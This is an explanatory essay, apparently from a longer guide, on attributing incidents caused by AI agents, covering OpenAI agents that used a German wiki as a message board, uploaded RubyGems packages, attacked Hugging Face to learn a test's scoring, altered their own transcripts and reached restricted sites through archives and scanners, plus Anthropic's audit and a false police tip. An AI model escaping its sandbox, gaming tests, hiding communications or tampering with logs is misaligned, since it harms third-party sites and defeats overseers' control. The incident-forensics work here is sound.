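The analyst then provisionally prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. Here, no clues are inconsistent with an internal run, one is inconsistent with a customer and two are inconsistent with an impostor. Before accepting that result, the analyst should check which clues it depends on and how it would change if they were wrong. Without the safeguards row, an internal run and a customer would be tied. Heuer also tells analysts to report how likely the rejected explanations are and to say in advance what new evidence would change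 their minds. On 4 September, an OpenAI account record naming a customer would have been such evidence.

The table is easier to argue about than a calculation, because a critic can point to one cell and say why it is wrong. But it loses information. The Azure edits have the same mark in all three columns, although they are more probable in an internal run than under the other two explanations. The table also has no place for a prior, so an analyst could overlook how many customers OpenAI has. Counting inconsistent clues also has the same problem as multiplication when the clues are dependent. If the analyst gave the visits and the stop separate rows, the impostor explanation would have three clues against it, with no new evidence.

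Some experimental evidence counts against the procedure. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability problem to analysts who had just trained in the procedure and to others from the same group who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. But when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to be consistent with each other and then averaged the analysts' answers, the average error fell by 61%. For a case like the wiki, this suggests asking several people to estimate the probabilities separately before anyone multiplies them.

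### Terms for confidence

Most readers of an attribution will see neither a table nor a calculation, only a phrase such as "high confidence". In 2018 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published a short document called *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* that defines three levels:

- **High confidence** means that the evidence and its context put the judgement beyond a reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative.
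- **Moderate confidence** means that the evidence is clear and convincing, and that there are only circumstantial cases for the alternatives.
- **Low confidence** means that more than half of the evidence points one way, but that there are significant gaps in the information.

Confidence in this sense is different from probability and has more to do with how solid the basis for a judgement is. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The agencies have a separate scale for probability, on which "likely" covers 55% to 80% and "very likely" covers 80% to 95%. The 92% for an internal run would count as "very likely", but it comes from figures that nobody has measured, and a change in the prior reduces it to 57%, which is only just "likely".

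An investigator should give a separate confidence level for each question, because the evidence was stronger for some than for others. The public evidence of 4 September justified high confidence that the editors were AI agents, and very probably also that they used OpenAI's models or services. It supported at most moderate confidence that OpenAI was the operator, since a customer was still a reasonable alternative. Even low confidence would have been generous for the claim that the agents were being tested rather than trained, which collusion.wiki itself treated as uncertain.

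The guide also lists the kinds of evidence that analysts look for: an attacker's habits and methods, infrastructure, malware, intent and information from outside sources. The wiki held plenty of evidence about habits, methods and infrastructure. The agents' apparent intent, to get quiz answers right, did little to identify the operator. Outside information came from two people familiar with the matter, who told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. Unlike the names or the cloud addresses, the two people's statements didn't depend on anything the agents had done, and an impostor could not have forged them from a rented machine. But both people were anonymous, and readers could not judge how much they had seen for themselves.

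### The confirmation

The researchers call their account on collusion.wiki a "best guess" and say the agents "appear to be" internal to OpenAI. Their argument about safeguards was meant to answer the possibility that an outside customer was running the agents on OpenAI's models. *Ars Technica*, in *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, called the link to OpenAI an educated guess.

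TNW described the attribution as circumstantial because the researchers inferred it from names, cloud addresses and behaviour, without access to OpenAI. That is accurate, but circumstantial evidence can be very strong, and most evidence in computer security is circumstantial. TNW found the agents' behaviour more convincing than their names, because the agents made backup pages when the moderator began deleting, which a simple scraping program would not do. But this shows only that the editors were agents working together, since a customer's agents could have made the same pages.

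Nolan also writes of "strong circumstantial evidence", but the phrase refers to whether OpenAI had known of the incident, not to who ran the agents. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* lists the names, the Azure share, the ChatGPT-User traffic and the visits as evidence linking the activity to OpenAI. All four would also fit a customer running the agents, and the list leaves out the argument from safeguards.

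On Friday 4 September, before the report came out, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to findings it had not seen. The spokesperson also said the activity in Germany was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident. The company could hardly have known this unless it had already looked into the matter. On Saturday OpenAI said its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

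"Its agents" probably means OpenAI's own agents, although the phrase could also refer to a customer's agents that ran on OpenAI's models. In the rest of the statement, as SiliconANGLE reports it, OpenAI regarded the activity as another instance of the misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended) that it had already documented in research on its internal coding agents. OpenAI would also have had strong reason to mention a customer if one had been responsible.

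The odds rule can include OpenAI's statement as one more clue. Suppose OpenAI was 50 times as likely to make that statement if it had run the agents itself as if it had not. Even an investigator who initially thought a customer was ten times as likely as OpenAI to have run the agents, and so put the probability that OpenAI ran them at only 57% on Friday, would have put it above 98% by Saturday evening.

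The confirmation doesn't show whether 57% or 92% was the better estimate, because an internal run was the leading explanation in both. To find out, investigators would need to record their probabilities in many cases before learning the answers, then check whether about nine in ten of their 90% judgements were right.

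## Carrying an attribution over to other incidents

OpenAI's confirmation gave investigators about 18,000 messages from agents with a known operator. Investigators could search other websites for the habits seen in these messages and, where they found enough of them, attribute that activity to OpenAI too. In this step, called linkage, investigators judge that two sets of traces come from the same source, then apply what they know about one set to the other.

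A link between incidents can rest on shared targets, methods, names or timing. Within a week, researchers used such similarities to connect the wiki agents with the attack on RubyGems in May. By the end of September, others had extended the link to government websites in Australia and the United States, and much more tentatively to Canada.

### How a mistake travels

Suppose investigators are 98% sure that OpenAI ran swarm A, 90% sure that swarm B had the same operator as A, and 85% sure that swarm C had the same operator as B. If those judgements are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 75%. That is a minimum for the probability that OpenAI ran C, because it could have done so even if some of these judgements are wrong, but the judgements alone don't justify a higher figure.

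That figure is easy to omit. Someone who later connects swarm D to C may describe C only as "previously attributed to OpenAI", and readers won't know there was already a one in four chance that at least one earlier link was wrong.

An imitator can cause more than one wrong attribution. Suppose a prankster wrote the messages in B and always misspelled "dataset" as "datset". Investigators who add B to their sample of OpenAI activity will treat the misspelling as a habit of OpenAI's agents. They may then blame OpenAI for anything else the prankster writes, and for strangers' messages that contain the same misspelling. Investigators can avoid this problem by comparing each new incident directly with activity that OpenAI has confirmed.

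Investigators must also account for how they found the similarity. Many of the volunteers searched for text from the German wiki, so the sites they found were bound to contain some of it. If a phrase has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on an unrelated page, a search of a billion pages will find about a thousand unrelated pages. A second similarity that was not part of the search is much better evidence.

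### RubyGems in May

When the packages first appeared, nobody publicly connected them with an AI developer. On 12 May Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team announced a "major malicious attack" on the store and wrote that the packages were "mostly targeting us". Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) named Mend.io, the security company where Mensfeld works, as the main target. This was probably a misreading of "us", since the post was about an attack on RubyGems. The article also quotes Marty Haught, a board member of Ruby Central, the nonprofit behind RubyGems, calling the activity a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign".

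The security company Socket studied more than 150 of the packages and named the campaign GemStuffer. The packages collected pages from British councils' websites, including meeting calendars and agendas from Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark that anyone could already read. According to The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026), Socket did not think the packages were designed to infect large numbers of developers, because many had few or no downloads and their code was repetitive and noisy. Socket described the packages accurately but did not explain their purpose.

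A comment in one package described the code as a "malicious crawler" for Southwark documents from January 2026. An analyst who assumed a human wrote it would reasonably have taken it as a confession. If a model wrote it, the comment is weaker evidence of intent, because the model may have been describing what such code usually does.

### The attribution to OpenAI

Kitts and colleagues credit Wiedermann-Möller with discovering that agents had probably uploaded the packages. On 11 September three of the four researchers behind the wiki report attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents, giving three main reasons.

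The researchers ran some of the packages through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, which classified them as entirely AI-generated. Kitts and colleagues treat this as evidence of an agent swarm but not of OpenAI's involvement. The inference to a swarm needs more support, because a person can ask a model to write a package and then upload it by hand. The pace of the uploads, more than 2,000 packages over 11 and 12 May, provides some of that support.

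**Many of the names pointed to OpenAI.** Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 listed "oai" as their author, and one listed the contact address openaixyz65947@gmail.com. Anyone could have typed these, and models from other companies often use OpenAI's name by mistake. The names are more useful for linking the packages to the wiki, where agents gave themselves names such as "OAIResearchMar26". The first "oai" package dates from 8 May, more than two weeks before the first successful edit on DSEWiki, so whoever named it could not have copied the idea from there.

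**The RubyGems activity resembled the wiki agents' work.** The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes a comparison of the two. The packages uploaded in June sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, and those uploaded in May mostly sought different files of a similar kind. Across the campaign, 1,397 packages mentioned r.jina.ai, a service that converts web pages to text, which the wiki agents had also used heavily. Many packages mentioned example.com, which the wiki agents had used to test whether they could post.

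In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) finds this resemblance the most convincing of the three grounds, but its parts are not equally strong. Programmers everywhere use example.com in tests because it is reserved for examples. A text-conversion service is less widely used, but it is popular with people who build AI tools, so agents from several developers could well use it. The 49 files are much harder to explain as coincidence.

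This evidence concerns only the 83 packages uploaded over three hours on 18 June. The link between the wiki and the 2,000 packages uploaded in May depends more on names, methods and a general similarity between the tasks. Using the June packages to tie the whole campaign to the wiki requires a further assumption that the same operator was responsible for the uploads in both months.

Shared files are also weaker evidence if both groups of agents were answering questions from a public test, because two developers that download the same questions will send their agents to the same obscure pages. To weigh the 49 files as evidence, an investigator would need to know whether the questions behind them were public.

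Kitts and colleagues add that agents also used RubyGems packages when they attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. This makes an impostor less likely, because an impostor would have had trouble getting agents inside OpenAI. But the connection is a similarity of method, and agents of different origins can arrive at the same method if it works.

Which packages belong to the campaign is also uncertain. The researchers date the first package from an OpenAI agent to 5 May, three days before any package had "oai" in its name, so they must have included it for a reason other than its name. If an ordinary spammer uploaded junk during the same two days in May, some of it may be among the 2,000. Such mistakes would hardly affect the conclusion about the whole campaign, but they would matter to someone trying to establish who uploaded a particular package.

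### What the researchers could not see, and OpenAI's reply

Kitts and colleagues worked from the public packages and spoke to RubyGems and RubyDoc.info, a site that publishes documentation for Ruby packages. They had no access to the agents' chain of thought, so they did not know why the agents had chosen RubyGems or whether the approach had worked. The agents had also tried to steal users' API keys. According to *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (Deutscher, 2026), RubyGems told the researchers that it had found no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw involved, but the researchers could not rule it out.

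*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that RubyGems could not tell who had written the packages, although it ran the service and had dealt with the attack as it happened. Three outsiders got further in identifying who was responsible by comparing the attack with another incident.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had been involved and described their tasks as benign. It told *The Wall Street Journal* that the agents had used RubyGems to collect public data from the web, which they were not supposed to be able to reach. With this confirmation, the link between the RubyGems activity and OpenAI is about as firm as the link for the wiki. Constantin describes the confirmation as covering an incident in May, so it is less clear that it extends to the uploads on 18 June, although the 49 shared files make those uploads the easiest to connect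 with the wiki agents.

According to Kitts and colleagues, OpenAI had not told RubyGems of its role before their report. In Willison's view, either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the other incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. In both cases, a developer's silence about an incident is poor evidence that its agents were not involved.

### The urlquery.net scans

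The RubyGems researchers started with one attack and looked for its source, whereas Cable and colleagues, in research published by Transluce on 23 September, started with a service that many agents might have used. The service, a link scanner called urlquery.net, publishes records of its scans. The researchers collected about 30,000 records of scans that potentially came from agents, dated from November 2025 to September 2026. These include attempted attacks on three providers of public data. None of the attacks appear to have succeeded.

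A timeline in the research marks its evidence as either "higher confidence" or "moderate confidence". The text makes further distinctions about who was responsible:

| Activity on urlquery.net | Dates | Conclusion about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for theme park and Thai government data | November 2025 | Possibly the same agents, on weaker evidence |
| Search for Thai drug-enforcement statistics | 6 March 2026 | An agent; the same technique appears in thousands of later requests |
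| Attempted attack on the University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | Agents, but with no direct link to the confirmed swarm |
| Attempted attack on Data USA | 28 May | Linked to the confirmed swarm |
| Attempted attack on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Linked to the confirmed swarm |

Cable and colleagues base the two links to the confirmed swarm on shared targets, tactics and timing. They do not directly link the New Mexico attack to the swarm, although it came through the same scanner two days before the attempt on Data USA, and earlier reporting on the wiki had shown agents interacting with the library's site. Many people can use a public scanner in the same week, and a digital library is a plausible target for any agent looking for an old document. Leaving the attack out also keeps it from being used to link further incidents to the swarm.

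The timing is stronger evidence than usual. The technique first seen on 6 March became common in mid-April, and its use collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. If the two were unrelated and the technique's use was equally likely to collapse on any day in a ten-week period, the chance of a match was 1 in 70. If one operator ran both, assume an even chance that it would stop both on the same day. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 ÷ (1/70), or 35, in favour of a single operator. The ratio was at most 1.15 for an attack that fell on one of the wiki's many editing days.

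The figure of 35 is generous, because the researchers could see both curves before they decided which drop to compare. A fault at a shared cloud provider could also have stopped two operators at once. Still, the match would be hard to explain if the two sets of agents were unrelated.

The November activity is several steps from anything OpenAI has confirmed. To attribute it to OpenAI, an investigator has to link the November searches to those in March, the March searches to the thousands that began in April, and those later searches to the wiki agents. Cable and colleagues found that the November searches went to some of the same sources as later ones but were less sophisticated, and they are less confident that the same agents were involved.

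The researchers suggest that agents may have learned the later behaviour over one or more training runs. If so, the simpler methods seen in November would be expected from an earlier stage. With this explanation, both similarities and differences can look like evidence of a link, because identical methods in November would also have supported a common origin. The researchers write only that the evidence is consistent with the idea and does not prove it. Investigators could test it with the developer's training records, but probably not with more scans from November.

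The public scans are also an incomplete sample, because urlquery.net users can make private scans and agents may have reached the same targets by other routes. Finding no successful attacks in the data therefore doesn't show that all the attacks failed.

### The Australian confirmation

On the day Transluce published, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues added a note that these incidents "likely" overlapped with the attempted attack they had found on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government health statistics agency.

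This is good support for their method, since they had tied that attack to OpenAI's swarm from public records. The test is imperfect because the two accounts may describe different events. Albanese spoke of websites that agents had infiltrated, whereas the researchers found a few attempts and no sign that any had worked. The agents may have succeeded by a route that left no public scan, or the government may have been describing activity on other sites.

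The confirmation makes the link to Data USA, in the same dataset, somewhat more credible, because the researchers used the same kinds of evidence there as in the confirmed case. It adds much less support for the New Mexico and November 2025 links, where the researchers had already judged the evidence to be weaker.

### American and Canadian government sites

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can act as a relay because it saves pages on request. The researchers found aggressive but apparently unsuccessful attempts to extract more from public websites, including those of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. They found no case of agents reaching non-public information.

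In the largest example, on 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site with data on civil rights in schools, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. The requests fit a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of difficult search tasks published by Google. The question is which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. The agents had requested data on that measure for the same year and the same four states.

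The match is very good evidence that the agents were trying to answer a search question and had no particular interest in the department, but it does little to show who ran them, because any developer can download Google's questions.

More than 10,000 requests contained a tag beginning with "oai", which points more directly to OpenAI. Of those requests, 99.6% fit the same question. Cable and colleagues give the example "oai17816834089056622". Its first ten digits, read as a Unix time, give 08:03:28 UTC on 17 June, and the other seven look like a fraction of a second. Arquivo.pt dated its copy 08:03:45, about 16 seconds later. Some of the RubyGems packages also had names that combined "oai" with the current time.

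Programmers often add the current time to a request to avoid getting an old saved copy, so the number would be weak evidence without the three letters before it. The full tag is more distinctive, and it was recorded in June, long before anyone had published a link between such names and OpenAI's agents. But it appears in only about 5% of the requests. Attributing the rest depends on their having the same target on the same day, which is reasonable evidence for a site that seldom receives 200,000 requests of this kind. OpenAI has since said that its models engaged with US government websites, as Huamani and Burke reported.

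The Canadian evidence is weaker. On 28 May and 9 June, Arquivo.pt recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, apparently in search of divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them were attempted attacks. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI, but they note that activity they had attributed to OpenAI from the same period involved similar tactics, including the use of Arquivo.pt and an interest in obscure information.

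Another developer's agents could show those same similarities during a search test. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reached real systems during tests in 2026, so investigators can't assume that every such agent was OpenAI's. Each incident that OpenAI confirms makes that assumption more tempting, because investigators gain another example of OpenAI's agents to compare with but still have few from other developers.

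### Fake posts and contaminated data

Soon after the wiki report came out, fake posts appeared on the sites the agents had used, and someone added invented text to a real transcript.

An altered transcript is harder to detect than a wholly invented one because most of it is genuine. If a transcript has 40 messages and two are invented, a reader who checks five at random against the original pages has about a 76% chance of finding all five genuine. That reader might then trust the transcript and quote one of the invented messages, which is likely to be the most dramatic part. Comparing the whole text with an older copy would reveal both additions.

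Investigators have three main ways to protect a dataset from this kind of contamination.

A **cut-off date** excludes everything posted after the methods became public. It is simple and doesn't require judging whether a post seems authentic, but the right date depends on the clue. The wiki agents' habits became widely known on 4 September, the comparison with RubyGems on 11 September and the urlquery.net data on 23 September. The pages and package names had been public since May, so an imitator could have found them earlier, though few people would have known they were worth copying.

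A cut-off also discards genuine activity. Cable and colleagues found similar scans as late as 16 September, twelve days after the wiki report. If the agents ran those scans, their behaviour had continued. But by then volunteers were tracing the agents' activity, and some may have scanned the same addresses to see what would happen. The September scans are therefore weaker evidence than similar ones from May, even if nobody was trying to deceive.

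An edit history shows when each change reached a page and under what name. If someone adds a sentence on 6 September to a message that was already there on 20 June, the two versions will differ. Comparing them can reveal later changes to old messages, but it doesn't show that a new message is genuine, because an imitator can choose any name that is free. The comparison also depends on the site, since a wiki that discards short edits may have no earlier version, and an administrator may be able to delete the relevant part of the history.

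An **archived copy** held by someone else guards against changes at the original site. One of the RubyGems packages, "oaifetchgemugkejy", has a separate record in OSV, a public database of security problems in open-source software. That record, *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), was published on 7 July and last modified on 23 July, six weeks before the wiki report. It therefore rules out an imitator who read about "oai" names in September, but not a prankster who uploaded the package in May.

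Archives also have gaps, so a copy from 10 June can't confirm a message posted on 15 June, and a missing message may mean only that nobody saved the page that day. Many archives save pages on request, so a forger could post a fake message, ask an archive to save it, and cite the copy as proof. The copy would be good evidence that the message was on the page at that time, but not that an agent wrote it.

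The Arquivo.pt records are unusually useful here because the agents' own requests caused the archive to save the pages. Each copy is therefore also a trace of the agents' activity, with a date that the archive set. An imitator in September could send the archive similar requests, including the tags, but could not date them to June.

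## What a developer's own records can settle

The copies in the Arquivo.pt archive give reliable dates for the agents' requests, but they don't record who started the agents. If a developer started them, it should be able to look that up in its own records:

| Record | What it usually contains | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Job record | When a run started and stopped, on which machines, and who launched it | Whether the run was internal |
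| Prompt | The task and its rules | What the operator wanted |
| Transcript | The model's reasoning, its commands and the results | What each agent did, and why |
| Outbound network log | Connections from the developer's machines to the internet | Whether a request left its network |
| Account data | A customer's name, payments and API keys | Which customer ran the agent, if the run was not internal |

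### Matching a log entry to a run

The request for the page on cashiers' wages, from 203.0.113.7 at 02:04:17 UTC on 16 June, can serve as an example again. Suppose the cloud provider has confirmed that an AI developer rented the machine behind that address. The moderator sends the developer the log entry, and the developer's staff trace it:

1. The outbound network log contains a connection to the wiki at 02:04:17 from the private address 10.0.4.17.
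2. The job record shows that 10.0.4.17 belonged at that time to a test, which a researcher at the company had launched at 01:50.
3. The transcript from that test contains a request for the same page, followed by the text that the wiki returned.
4. The prompt asks for the average wage of a cashier in Ohio.

This establishes which model was used and who operated it. If the job record had led to a customer's session instead, the account data would have identified the customer.

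A transcript can also help when the agent reached the wiki through a relay. The outbound log would contain only a connection to the relay, but the transcript should still contain the wiki's address, because the agent had to specify the page it wanted.

Failing to find a record is weaker evidence than finding one, because the developer may have deleted the record or its systems may never have recorded which agent did what. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that many research runs used the same credential for an internal software store. Anyone reading that store's log would have needed more than the credential to tell one agent from another.

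### Hugging Face and OpenAI, 16 to 21 July

In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the developer each held part of the evidence, and for several days neither knew what the other had.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had informed law enforcement and had more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model was behind the agents. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both suggestions fit an outside attacker much better than the actual source, a developer testing its own model.

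Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the fuller timeline that Hugging Face published later, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents had taken over a test program that a stranger was hosting on another company's cloud, so the attack came from a machine with no obvious connection to OpenAI. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine, and it reconstructed the actions by comparing those logs with its own.

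According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets rather than anything a human attacker could sell. This suggested an unusual intruder, but it would fit a person who wanted to learn about hacking as well as an agent taking a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI had been running such a test. Its account and Hugging Face's give this picture of what each company could know:

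| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| By 13 | Someone had broken into its systems | It held records of the runs, but nobody had connected them with Hugging Face |
| 16 | AI agents were responsible, with model and operator unknown | It could read Hugging Face's public notice |
| 17 | OpenAI was asking about the incident as a customer | Its own data might be affected |
| 19 | Nothing new about the operator | An alert led to one of its own tests, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face |
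| 20 | OpenAI had found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | Its agents had held those credentials |
| 21 | It could name the operator publicly | It announced that its models were responsible |

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and staff began stopping the tests that afternoon. They also found that the agents had been storing files, some containing Hugging Face credentials, in an account with an outside service. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced them because of the attack.

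OpenAI reported only that the matching credentials made it possible that both companies were dealing with the same incident. The match was not conclusive because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also found the same outside storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's internal software store. An unrelated intruder would have been very unlikely to leave all three traces.

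Hugging Face could not safely have named OpenAI from the hostname alone. OpenAI might have been another target, or the intruder might have planted the name, and Hugging Face had already found that some of the activity was a decoy. Both explanations became much less plausible once OpenAI could compare the three clues with its own files and runs.

Most of this sequence comes from OpenAI, which had a reason to appear unaware. Its enquiry of 17 July is consistent with not knowing, but a company that suspected its own agents might have sent the same message to find out what the victim knew. Hugging Face took part in the exchanges, so it could contradict OpenAI's account of them, but it can't confirm what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. Willison's timeline puts the first contact on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does.

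### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI could have discovered the problem sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June an alert led staff to a run of the same cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the internal software store caused an outage, and the leaders handling it did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

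A spokesperson who denies involvement may be sincere and still be wrong. When a developer says it found no sign of its agents, an investigator should ask which records it checked and whether its research teams helped with the search.

The same records can also help investigators avoid linking unrelated incidents. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI reports that this activity came from an unrelated research run and that it has no evidence of a connection to the July attack. An outsider who later learned of the May activity would naturally link the two, because the target, the developer and the type of credential were the same.

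### What the transcripts added

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. Hugging Face's logs fit either motive, because an agent looking for solutions and one looking for scoring rules would open many of the same files.

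The transcripts also indicated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If Hugging Face had somehow identified only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had good reason to suspect an OpenAI customer.

Other people's involvement was harder to establish. OpenAI's records could not show who had set up the program that the agents took over, which ran on someone else's cloud account. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to say that an unknown third party had set up the program and named it after CyberGym, a public cybersecurity test. The maintainers of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, had no part in OpenAI's use of it.

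### What the independent investigators could check

By 24 July, AI executives were pressing OpenAI to explain the incident. The company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). It also let Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examine its records. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report.

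They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. The official scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material was from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier training runs, the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems, or how well OpenAI had investigated. Their findings are therefore good evidence about what the agents did during the attack, but not about what OpenAI's managers knew in May or June.

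OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching its records, so the investigators checked whether the searches had missed anything important. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 is large enough for this check, because if the collection had covered only 80% of the messages, the chance of tracing 95 or more of the 100 would have been far below one in a thousand. But the check could not reveal agents that had attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

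The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct them. The investigators' approximate times were enough to show how the attack developed over several days. Matching one command to one line in Hugging Face's logs would require more precise times or relying on the command's content.

Three people could not read all this in six days, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes). They used AI agents for most of the reading, which cost about $400,000. The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time.

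They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, but could not rule out that it had. Checking with models from several developers would have been useful, although OpenAI would have had to let another company's model read its confidential records.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the findings, but the investigators write that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims, so the two reports do not necessarily confirm each other on every point. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. However, Wijk and colleagues say that the instructions told agents to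 use only the intended method, which is evidence that OpenAI did not ask for the attack.

### Altered and missing records

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, apparently in small experiments. They looked for larger or subtler changes and found none, but could not rule them out. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements could both be true if OpenAI keeps those logs separately from the transcripts it supplied. Settling this would require comparing those logs with the transcripts for the affected runs.

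The alterations barely weaken the conclusion that OpenAI ran the agents. Hugging Face's logs, the files in the outside account and the message board all support it, and an agent that changed its own transcript would not have changed those records by doing so. The alterations matter more for narrower questions, such as which agent ran a particular command.

Efforts to stop an attack can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its software store in early July, it preserved the old storage but cleared the message board. On 20 July it wiped and reinstalled machines that the agents had compromised. Leaving an intruder in place to preserve evidence would have been reckless, but a company can copy a machine's disk before wiping it.

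OpenAI also shut down the internal model and put it in restricted storage, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't test how it behaved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

### When the developer stays silent

A developer may know the answer and keep it to itself. It may fear lawsuits, want to protect a product launch, or still be unsure what happened. OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki incident for weeks before the researchers published their findings.

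The length of OpenAI's delay over Hugging Face depends on the starting point. Tom's Hardware counts ten days from the weekend of the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* counts five from Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it says it found the connection, and told the public a day later. If OpenAI's account is accurate, most of the ten days passed before it found the connection, and a stricter disclosure rule would have saved little time. In the wiki case, OpenAI knew and did not publish, so such a rule could have made a real difference.

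TNW objects that OpenAI disclosed general risks but withheld particular incidents. At about the time OpenAI was keeping quiet about the wiki, it said that its new model, Astra, sometimes tries to evade human oversight. That statement doesn't help a website's owner trace a visitor, because the owner needs dates, addresses and page names to compare with a log.

### Anthropic's audit and the Philadelphia tip

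After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It started with its records and looked for victims, the reverse of the usual order in an investigation. The review led Anthropic to disclose the six runs in Irregular's test environments that had affected three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a random check of a few hundred would probably have missed all six.

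TNW slightly overstates its case in arguing that outside researchers and manual audits had found such incidents and automated detection never had. An automated alert prompted OpenAI to start investigating on 19 July, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems. The company identified Hugging Face as a victim only after its staff traced the activity by hand.

An audit can reveal only the activity it examines. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described further actions by Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

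In one of these cases, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. This was the same month as OpenAI's disclosure, so Anthropic's earlier audit may have missed the tip or may not have covered the run that produced it. According to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (*The Business Times*, 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

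The police had the tip all along, but it had been marked as spam, and police don't trace every spam message. Even a careful detective could have looked for a prankster or a troubled witness without considering an AI company's test. Anthropic was better placed to recognise what had happened because it could use its records to connect the message to the run that produced it. The delay did little damage in this case, but if detectives had taken the tip seriously, they could have spent two months on a false lead that Anthropic's records would have disproved.

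### Preserving the evidence

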